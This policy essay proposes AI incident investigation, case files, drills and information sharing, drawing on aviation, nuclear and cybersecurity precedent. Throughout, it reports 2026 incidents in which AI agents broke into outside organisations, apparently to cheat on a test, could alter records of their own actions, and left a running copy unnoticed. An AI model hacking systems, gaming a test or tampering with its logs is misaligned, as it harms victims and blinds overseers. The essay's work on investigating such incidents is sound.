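Such an investigation would first establish the facts of the incident, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the root cause, and examine whether a particular stage of training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the behaviour appeared suddenly. It would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. The table compares the access METR asked for, as reported by The Decoder,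 with the access the investigators got at OpenAI.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 records, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
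| Review of planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, within a four-week inquiry |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could settle arguments that reading logs cannot. Retraining a large model could be very expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller ones and hope that the results applied to the large one.

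METR accepts that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. Similarly, the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report about a month after a major crash and addresses the cause later.

### The case against outside access, and the replies

An investigator who can search a lab's training data will learn secrets that are very valuable to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much protecting such secrets can limit a public report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning.

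Redaction does less harm to what investigators learn, because they have seen the evidence and can recognise a similar pattern at the next company even if they are not allowed to describe it in public. They can use that knowledge only if their confidentiality agreements allow it. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting certain confidential information by law, and the NTSB already works under legal limits on disclosing trade secrets.

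Security is a harder objection, because an investigator who visits every lab becomes an attractive target for spies. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The safest arrangement is the one OpenAI used, in which investigators work on the company's premises and the model stays there.

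There are also few people who can do this work, but an investigating body would not have to be large. Examining all nine known break-ins of 2026, with five people spending three months on each, would have taken 135 person-months, or about 11 full-time investigators for a year. Investigating incidents with a shared cause together would have reduced the total. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents, so money may be less of a constraint than hiring people before the labs do.

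The most serious objection concerns the investigators' independence, because METR needs good relations with the companies it examines. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that worry.

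The terms have improved somewhat since. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not do so or redact anything. For the November assessment, METR had much greater access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Both arrangements still depended on Anthropic's consent.

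Public authorities can compel answers but lack METR's expertise. California has subpoenaed OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and later chaired a hearing on rogue agents. METR's president testified there, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Legislators can ask for such facts, but few employ people who could tell whether a lab's answer was complete.

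Arnold and Llerena would combine the two in a federal body modelled on the NTSB, which could demand documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. Investigations would have clear triggers and be limited to the incident, and one agency would have priority so that companies didn't face several inquiries at once. Legal powers might make companies less forthcoming than OpenAI was with the outsiders it invited. But an investigator with a subpoena could have examined May and June, when OpenAI's staff missed the warning signs, as well as July.

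### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

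The accord creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". It allows for laws later, and some members of Congress had already proposed mandatory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors the Commerce Department would accredit.

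Regular audits could give outsiders much of the preparation that METR and Redwood lacked in July. An auditor who already knew how OpenAI stored its records would not have needed three visits to get the right ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord and announces that a METR team has started to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

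This kind of access matters because the danger may appear long before a model is ready for sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded work, but the point is correct, since one of the two models in the attack was never meant for release.

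Audits build more shared experience when the companies use the same auditor. A shared auditor would see as many incidents as the pooled team in the earlier example, while auditors hired by each company would see as few as the separate company teams. METR is already close to being a shared auditor, since it has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it reported that one of its staff and a Redwood colleague had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and another METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring. The accord has the companies meet regularly to set standards, and they could let auditors compare cases at those meetings.

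In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so companies make few safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. This objection is weaker for incident investigations, because an investigator can establish what an agent did and which alerts staff ignored without an agreed way to measure a model's safety. A collection of such cases would also help researchers develop the missing methods.

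The accord's four layers don't include incident investigation, and an auditor would be a poor choice to lead an investigation at its own client. A firm that had approved OpenAI's controls in June would have had a strong incentive in August to blame something other than those controls. Congress addressed a similar conflict in aviation in 1975 by separating the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which regulates airlines, so that the board could criticise the department. An AI auditor could likewise give its records and knowledge of the company to an investigator who had never approved the controls.

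## Keeping experience usable between rare incidents

Findings from one investigation help in the next emergency only if responders can find them and know how to use them. By then the original team may have split up, and the developer may have retired the model. A good written record helps, but some knowledge stays with the people who were there, and even they get slower without practice.

### What to write down

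A responder needs to know what earlier incidents looked like before anyone understood them, and which repairs failed. The table shows an invented entry from a hospital whose triage software began ranking patients wrongly.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | From about 09:00 on 3 March, the software ranked patients with breathing trouble below patients with sprains. It gave no error messages. A nurse noticed at 13:20. |
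| System | Triage model version 4.2, receiving data from ward monitors that the hospital had installed that morning |
| First diagnosis | A faulty model update, because the vendor had released one the week before |
| Repair that failed | Technicians went back to version 4.1. This took five hours, and the rankings stayed wrong. |
| Repair that worked | The new monitors sent oxygen readings under a different name, so the software treated them as missing and assumed they were normal. Technicians corrected the name. |
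| Quick test | Run 50 old cases again. If the rankings haven't changed, suspect the incoming data. |
| Evidence kept | All inputs, rankings and settings from 1 to 4 March, and a working copy of version 4.2 |
| Still unknown | Whether the delay harmed any patients |
| Whom to call | The technician who led the repair; the vendor's duty engineer |
| Review date | When the vendor releases version 5 |

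The line about the failed repair may be the most valuable. This hospital lost five hours on that repair, and the next hospital could avoid that delay by running the quick test first. The mistaken diagnosis is also worth keeping, because another sensible technician would probably suspect the update too.

Whoever keeps the file should index it by symptom as well as by cause, because a caller usually knows only the symptoms. Recording the model version helps later responders judge whether the case still applies. Preserving the evidence lets somebody test a new explanation years later, or find something the first team missed. In August 2026, Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it still had the transcripts from January.

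Public databases contain little of this. The best known, the AI Incident Database, mainly collects news reports of harm involving AI. A journalist covering the hypothetical hospital would probably name the hospital and the vendor and describe the danger to patients, but would have no reason to mention the five hours lost on version 4.1. The database is more useful to people who study which harms occur. For example, the OECD based its common reporting framework partly on the database.

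Its founder, McGregor, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that after eight years they mostly have not, partly because companies fear that written records will help people sue them. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements.

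That would prevent many repeats, but a requirement is a poor substitute for the case itself. The requirement "Reject patient records with no oxygen reading" would stop the same fault at this hospital but would not help a responder elsewhere recognise a similar fault in the blood pressure data.

McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because agencies already know how to collect security data and the politics are easier. A government file that began this way would leave out the triage failure, because it involved no attacker. Hospitals would need to keep records of such cases themselves or send them to a shared desk.

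### What pilots report

Aviation has the longest-running large collection of near-miss reports. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

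NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes what followed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to fund a national reporting system but asked NASA to run it, so that pilots would not be reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month from pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

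The FAA offers people who report their own mistakes limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident;
- sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it;
- has had no other violation in the past five years;
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and did not show a lack of competence.

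According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and sometimes phone the reporter for details. If they see a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, though NASA can't order anyone to act. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move a ground marking that crews could miss in bad weather. NASA has sent about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, roughly one for every 280.

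The reports are better for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are. The FAA warns that nobody checks most of the reports, that many people never file one, and that some people file mainly to protect themselves. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports go into the searchable database, so even a careful count of the database would be misleading.

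Near misses also have advantages over crashes as a source of lessons. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that they happen far more often and that the crew survives to explain them.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many lives the system has saved, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". As with crash investigations, too much else in aviation improved over the same years to isolate the system's effect. NASA does say it contributed to several important changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting the crew during critical parts of a flight. The programme's record also shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust whoever receives the reports.

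Anonymity would be harder to protect in an AI version of NASA's aviation incident reporting system. NASA removes names and destroys the original reports, and until 1995 it also removed the make and model of the aircraft. Removing the model version from an AI incident record would make the record much less useful, but leaving it in may let readers easily guess the company, since only a few train the most advanced models.

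Destroying the originals would also destroy evidence that later responders might need. One solution is to keep two records. An engineer could send a confidential report to a shared desk, which would pass on an anonymous warning, while the lab kept its own logs and the full case history.

### How nuclear operators check that lessons stick

The American nuclear industry learned a similar lesson after greater harm. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had not been clearly warned about the earlier case, made the same mistake, and the reactor's core partly melted.

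The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined. INPO circulates lessons from members' plants, inspects the plants, accredits training programmes and helps with recurring faults. Experts from other power companies join its inspections. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to harsh but private reviews and to the involvement of chief executives, who must attend a meeting where members discuss the results.

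The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the Chernobyl disaster, does similar work internationally. According to its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, WANO expects members to carry out the recommendations in these reports, and visiting reviewers evaluate whether they have done so effectively. Since the Fukushima disaster in 2011, WANO has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two.

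WANO's reviewers return to check whether anyone acted on a warning, whereas NASA can only send one. AI labs could adopt WANO's practice. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, reviewers could have visited each lab to check whether agents could still alter the records of their own actions. Labs would accept neutral reviewers more readily than a rival's engineers.

The evidence that nuclear safety improved is fairly strong. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) followed 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991 and measured their risk of an unplanned shutdown. Most such shutdowns start with a malfunction, and the sudden stop puts further strain on the equipment. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The estimates adjust for factors including the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage.

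The improvement also sped up as the reactors entered their second decade, when ordinary learning from experience usually slows. David and colleagues think this timing makes it plausible that the reforms after Three Mile Island played a major part, since many took years to complete.

They also note that the plants with the worst records improved most, which is where INPO and the regulator would have concentrated their efforts. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers reject that explanation because the best plants did not get worse, but a general improvement could have hidden any decline at the best plants. Regression to the mean can't explain, however, why the average risk halved.

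It is much harder to say how much of the credit belongs to INPO. Other changes happened at about the same time:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became much stricter after the accident. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat this as a sudden and permanent change. In the late 1980s the regulator kept several plants shut for years.
- The industry lost its favourable political and regulatory position, which *Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests made plants safer.
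- Plants began systematically calculating what could go wrong and how likely it was. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business* reports a study of more than 25,000 safety events, which found that their monthly number fell by 12% after plants adopted this method. Repeated failures, such as the same equipment breaking again, fell sharply.

INPO may well have been more effective because a utility that ignored its private warnings risked a public shutdown by the regulator. AI labs that copied INPO without a similar regulatory threat could get weaker results.

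Fewer shutdowns also don't guarantee fewer disasters. Before Unit 2 at Three Mile Island melted down, Unit 1 had the lowest shutdown risk of all 47 reactors, even though both units had the same valve flaw. A lab with very few minor incidents could similarly have a serious weakness that hasn't caused trouble yet.

### Practising for emergencies

The nuclear industry also invested heavily in simulator training. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, while the number of operating plants grew by only about two-thirds. The shutdown figures don't isolate the effect of this training, but medical studies have tested more directly whether rehearsing a rare emergency helps.

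In about 2% of births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, the baby's shoulder became stuck after the head was born. Staff then have only minutes to free the baby, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves of the arm. In 2000 the hospital began training all its midwives and obstetricians on a mannequin to handle this. The share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% (30 of 324) in the years before training to 2.3% (6 of 262) in the years after. There was no comparison hospital, so other improvements in care could explain part of the change.

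In a stricter test, researchers randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units either to a day of team training at a simulation centre or to no extra training, then followed about 28,000 births. Complications overall were equally common in both groups, but injuries from babies' shoulders getting stuck were about half as common in the trained units, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Practice may help most when an emergency calls for a known sequence of actions. AI incident responders have a few such procedures, including isolating a network, withdrawing credentials and finding every running copy of a model.

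Written instructions also help during an emergency. In an American experiment, 17 operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest, using checklists for some and memory for the others. They missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without them. The experiment didn't measure whether patients would survive, but the difference is large and checklists are inexpensive. A case file could supply checklists for AI incidents if somebody condenses its long entries first.

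Companies and governments have started to rehearse AI emergencies but have published little about what went wrong. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises in 2024 and used them to write its 2025 playbook on AI security. In a 2025 RAND exercise, players acting as senior American officials faced cyberattacks without knowing whether a hostile country or uncontrolled AI agents were behind them, and their options depended heavily on which it was. Hugging Face had a smaller version of this problem in July 2026, when it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

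Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which may help the companies influence the laws that follow but won't help an engineer stop an agent.

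A more useful drill would replay a real case. A lab could give its on-call staff only what OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June, when they advised that the test could continue, and see whether the staff pause it. Another drill could ask staff to stop every copy of a harmless test model, including one the organisers have hidden on a little-used system. OpenAI missed such a copy for six days in July. Organisers should record how long each step takes and publish the failures where they safely can, because other labs can learn more from a failed drill than from an announcement that a drill took place.

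These exercises would need to be frequent. Resuscitation skills begin to fade within months of a course, and an annual AI drill would also miss most changes in a lab's models and tools.

### Keeping the people

Even a detailed record leaves things out. A responder may remember that a log looked odd, or that a vendor's first answer was wrong, but not have thought it worth writing down. Interviewing everyone within a few days of the incident would capture more of these details. It also helps if several people from the team are still around.

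A shared team should send a less experienced colleague along on each case, even when one expert could manage alone, so that the experience is more likely to outlast staff turnover. Suppose each responder has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that at least one person who handled an incident is still there three years later is 42% if one person handled it and 81% if three did.

This calculation assumes that people leave independently, but a company could hire the whole team at once. A lab that has watched a team work through a crisis for six weeks knows whom it wants to hire, and can probably pay more than the team does. Contracts that forbid such moves are a poor solution. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a pact among labs not to hire from the team could break competition law.

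An easier solution is to let responders leave but keep access to them. A lab that hires a responder could agree to release them for, say, ten days a year when a case comes up that resembles one they have handled. They could not investigate that lab, and its rivals might refuse their help, but they could still advise a hospital or train new staff. The lab would also benefit from their experience, though other labs might not.

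### When the old case is the wrong one

AI developers replace their models within months, so parts of a case file will soon be out of date. An instruction that stops an agent may not work once the agent runs on the next model. A list of where a company keeps credentials will probably stay accurate longer, and the steps for notifying a victim longer still. Each entry should separate advice about the model from advice about the systems around it, and someone should retest the model advice whenever a new version arrives.

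OpenAI has encrypted the main model from the July attack. Retesting requires a copy of that model for comparison, so somebody will eventually need controlled access to it.

A subtler danger is that responders recognise a case too quickly. In an experiment in Rotterdam, 36 trainee doctors reviewed some cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had a different cause. Second-year trainees averaged about 1.6 points out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.2 on the other cases. First-year trainees showed no such drop. The second-years did better when they went back over the evidence step by step. The experiment was small, but it suggests that some experience can make people more likely to be misled by a past case.

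Responders to AI incidents will often have only one precedent, and it may be a famous one. After the summer of 2026, a team that finds an agent on an outside system might assume it is trying to cheat on a test, as OpenAI's agents were. If an outsider had taken control of the agent, the team could spend hours examining the test while the attacker continued.

A quick test before a repair can reduce the time lost to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose four out of five earlier incidents with the same symptoms had the same cause, and the repair for it takes five hours. Going straight to that repair wastes an hour on average, because it is the wrong one in one case out of five. A conclusive one-hour test would therefore save no time on average. If a new model has reduced the chance of that cause to one in two, the average waste rises to two and a half hours, and the test saves an average of an hour and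 a half. Responders should therefore test more, and rely less on records of past incidents, when the model is new.

Responders can ask one colleague to examine the evidence before reading any old cases, then compare that person's diagnosis with their own. Organisers can build the same habit in drills by occasionally choosing an incident that closely resembles a well-known case but has a different cause.

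## Why companies share or hold back

Response teams, case files and outside investigators all depend on companies telling others about their failures. A company that does so faces most of the consequences, while much of the benefit goes to others. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records and find its break-ins. OpenAI got a subpoena, a lawsuit from California and a list of questions from a senator. In September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, warned AI companies that humans would be accountable for "rogue" AI, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*.

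OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. A company is more tempted to stay silent when the victim hasn't noticed anything, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

### The costs and benefits of sharing

Suppose two labs have each had an incident that the other could learn from. A lab gains 5 units from receiving a full account and loses 3 units from giving one, through lawsuits, bad publicity and lost secrets. Each cell of the table shows Lab A's result, then Lab B's.

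| | Lab B shares | Lab B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| Lab A holds back | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Lab A is 3 units better off holding back whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both hold back and get nothing, although both would gain if they shared. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Labs deal with one another for years, so they could agree to exclude any lab that hides an incident. Between two labs this threat is weak, because incidents are rare. If each lab has an incident every 20 years on average and discounts future gains at 10% a year, future exchanges are worth only 1 unit to each lab, less than the 3 units it would save by staying silent once. Sharing is easier to sustain in a larger group. With six labs, each receives accounts from five others, and future exchanges are worth 11 units.

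The threat of exclusion works only if the other labs have a good enough chance of finding out. A lab that would lose 3 units by sharing an incident and 11 by being excluded still gains from hiding it if the chance of discovery is below 27% (3/11). If legal protection halved the loss from sharing, a chance of about 14% would be enough to deter hiding. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that legal protection and outside audits would work well together, because legal protection reduces the loss from sharing and audits make discovery more likely.

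Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed the problem more fully in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, each company spends money on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. When companies share what they learn, each can reach the same level of security for less money, so each spends less. Overall security can rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the lower spending. Unless companies are rewarded for sharing or penalised for withholding, each tries to use the others' information without contributing its own.

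Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) added competition for customers in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two companies sell rival products. Better security attracts buyers, but shared information may leak and damage the company that supplied it. Sharing and spending on security rise together in this model. Sharing is worth more when customers can easily switch between the products, and larger companies gain more from it.

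The second result is encouraging for AI labs, which are large and sell similar products. But the models give different predictions about what would happen to a lab's own responders after it joined a pool. If Gordon and colleagues are right, labs might cut their on-call staff and rely on the shared team, so a pool should require each member to keep a minimum number. Both models also cover companies attacked by outsiders. A lab whose own model attacked someone has more to hide than a company that was robbed, so the models probably understate its reluctance to share.

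### The record of sharing in cybersecurity

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body through which organizations in an industry exchange security information. President Clinton called for ISACs in 1998, and the financial industry opened one in 1999. Many other industries now have their own, including health care, electricity and aviation.

The financial centre had a prominent success in 2012 and 2013, when attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic. Banks that were attacked early described the traffic to the others, which could then prepare to block it. Conditions for sharing were unusually good because the banks had a common enemy, customers could already see that the websites were down, and no bank had to admit to an embarrassing mistake. A lab that has lost control of an agent has none of these advantages.

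ISACs also need reliable funding. The ISAC for state and local governments received federal money until September 2025, when the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ended its support. The ISAC then began charging for membership, which is hardest on small towns with few security staff.

The US government tried to make sharing nearly effortless through its free Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which began in 2016. The programme sends technical warning signs, or indicators, such as malicious internet addresses, directly between organisations' computers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2022 that most of this information lacked the context people needed to act on it. A further report in 2024 found that the number of indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. One federal agency had stopped contributing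 because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

Companies in the programme had legal protection throughout those years, so protection alone was not enough to sustain sharing. The programme also depended too heavily on a few large contributors. An AI pool with six labs would be just as vulnerable to losing one, but it would need far less information. One account of a failed repair, with the phone number of someone who was there, could help a responder more than a million internet addresses.

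### The 2015 law and its gaps

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that competition law should not stop them from sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies were still nervous, partly because a statement by federal agencies can't prevent private lawsuits. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the following year.

The 2015 law protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with one another or the federal government, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. It also limits regulators' use of the information against the company that supplied it, and lets companies share it without giving up legal privilege.

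The law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Since then Congress has repeatedly renewed it for short periods and let it lapse. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill included one but the Senate version did not.

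The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants any long renewal to limit government pressure on social media companies. Before the midterm elections, Roll Call suggested that a Democratic Senate could negotiate a version that took account of AI. Democrats won the Senate in November and take control in January.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that information sharing had not changed much, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, though he is well placed to judge. It suggests that uncertainty would harm AI incident sharing more than long-established cyber groups, because most AI incident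 sharing has yet to start.

The law would also cover only part of what AI responders need. The server names and stolen accounts that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack look like ordinary signs of a cyber threat, but an explanation of how training had encouraged the agents to cheat probably does not. If hospital triage software ranked patients wrongly because someone had renamed a data field, there would be no cyber threat. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI security requires, but would like Congress to update them.

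Companies have meanwhile lost a private place to talk to officials. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, created in 2006, let them discuss threats without the public-meeting rules that normally apply to federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. CISA was still developing a replacement in February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and planned to include working groups on particular topics. A new council could make meetings private again, but only legislation can give companies immunity from private lawsuits over what they say there. They would lack that immunity whenever the 2015 law lapses, and for any subject it doesn't cover.

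### Lawyers and unwritten reports

Fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down as well as what they share. American courts generally let a company withhold communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and material it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. This protection, called privilege, gives companies a reason to have their lawyers hire the investigators after an incident.

Courts don't always accept the arrangement. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach that had affected about 100 million Americans. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the judge found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. Capital One had also given it to about 50 employees and four regulators. A cautious lawyer could conclude that it is safer to share a report with few people, or not to have one written at all.

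Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found that many lawyers do think this way. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, they interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches and reviewed court cases. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited which employees could see the findings. They sometimes discouraged written reports altogether, and refused to give written findings to insurers and regulators in case sharing them ended the privilege. The interviews can't show exactly how often this happens, but almost any company that expects a lawsuit has the same incentive.

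These habits would remove the most useful parts of an AI case file. Responders at other companies want to know which warning signs staff dismissed and which repairs failed, but a lawyer suing the company that had the incident could use the same information. If investigators describe those things only by phone, the details are lost when the people on the call change jobs.

In July 2026, OpenAI used outside experts, including CrowdStrike, retained to assist its lawyers. This arrangement is common and doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything. Legal privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and OpenAI later published a detailed technical report. But CrowdStrike's investigators may have learned things they can't use to help their next client.

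A company can run two inquiries, one for its lawyers and one for its engineers. The retailer Target did this after its 2013 data breach, and a court let it withhold most of the material from the inquiry its lawyers had directed. A company that did the same after an AI incident could put its engineers' findings in a shared case file. Two inquiries would need twice as many investigators, who are scarce, so it would work better if both teams used the same preserved logs and the lawyers' team did only the work it needed to.

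### What AI companies have agreed to share

Labs and officials broadly accept that they need to share more. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

The most developed arrangement is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The six companies may exchange three types of information under it:

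- **Flaws**, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and details of who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The nine permitted purposes include testing models, improving safeguards, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and preparing incident response plans. The Forum says the agreement's first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and produced practical resources against misuse. It gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement achieved.

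The Forum's narrow scope makes companies more willing to take part, but a break-in by a lab's own model doesn't clearly fall within it. The lab could describe the agents' hacking ability as a capability of concern. However, the permitted use for incident response covers advance planning, and the Forum describes no arrangement for members to help one another during an emergency. The public record of July 2026 isn't encouraging either, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a private warning through the Forum.

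Some developers are also outside the agreement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startups. The Forum plans to bring in more developers and is considering how to share information with governments.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), which would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026, a CISA official described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. There has been little public sign of progress since.

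IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, opposes a separate AI-ISAC, which would compete with it. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that existing centres already exchange warnings about it. This argument is convincing for criminals who use AI to write phishing emails, but much weaker for agents that break rules without an attacker's involvement. The AI-ISAC might not handle those incidents either, since the Action Plan describes its subject as AI security threats.

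Another federal group started in July 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), it brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services, such as hospitals and banks. They share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI models and coordinate to avoid duplicating work. This could help a hospital fix a weakness before an attacker finds it. The group's announced purpose does not include helping a hospital whose AI system has failed, or a lab that can't control its agents.

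OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies had discussed creating an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body could usefully define a common incident form and log format. Nothing public suggests that the companies have agreed to lend one another responders.

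### Competition law

Competition law, or antitrust law, forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. Telling a rival how an agent escaped from a test does little harm to competition, but an agreement to delay new models might do a lot, even if the motive is safety.

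Legal uncertainty can deter labs from sharing information even when the law allows it. Just Security argues that company lawyers often can't tell engineers quickly whether they may call a competitor, and that official opinions take months. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers, and had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it.

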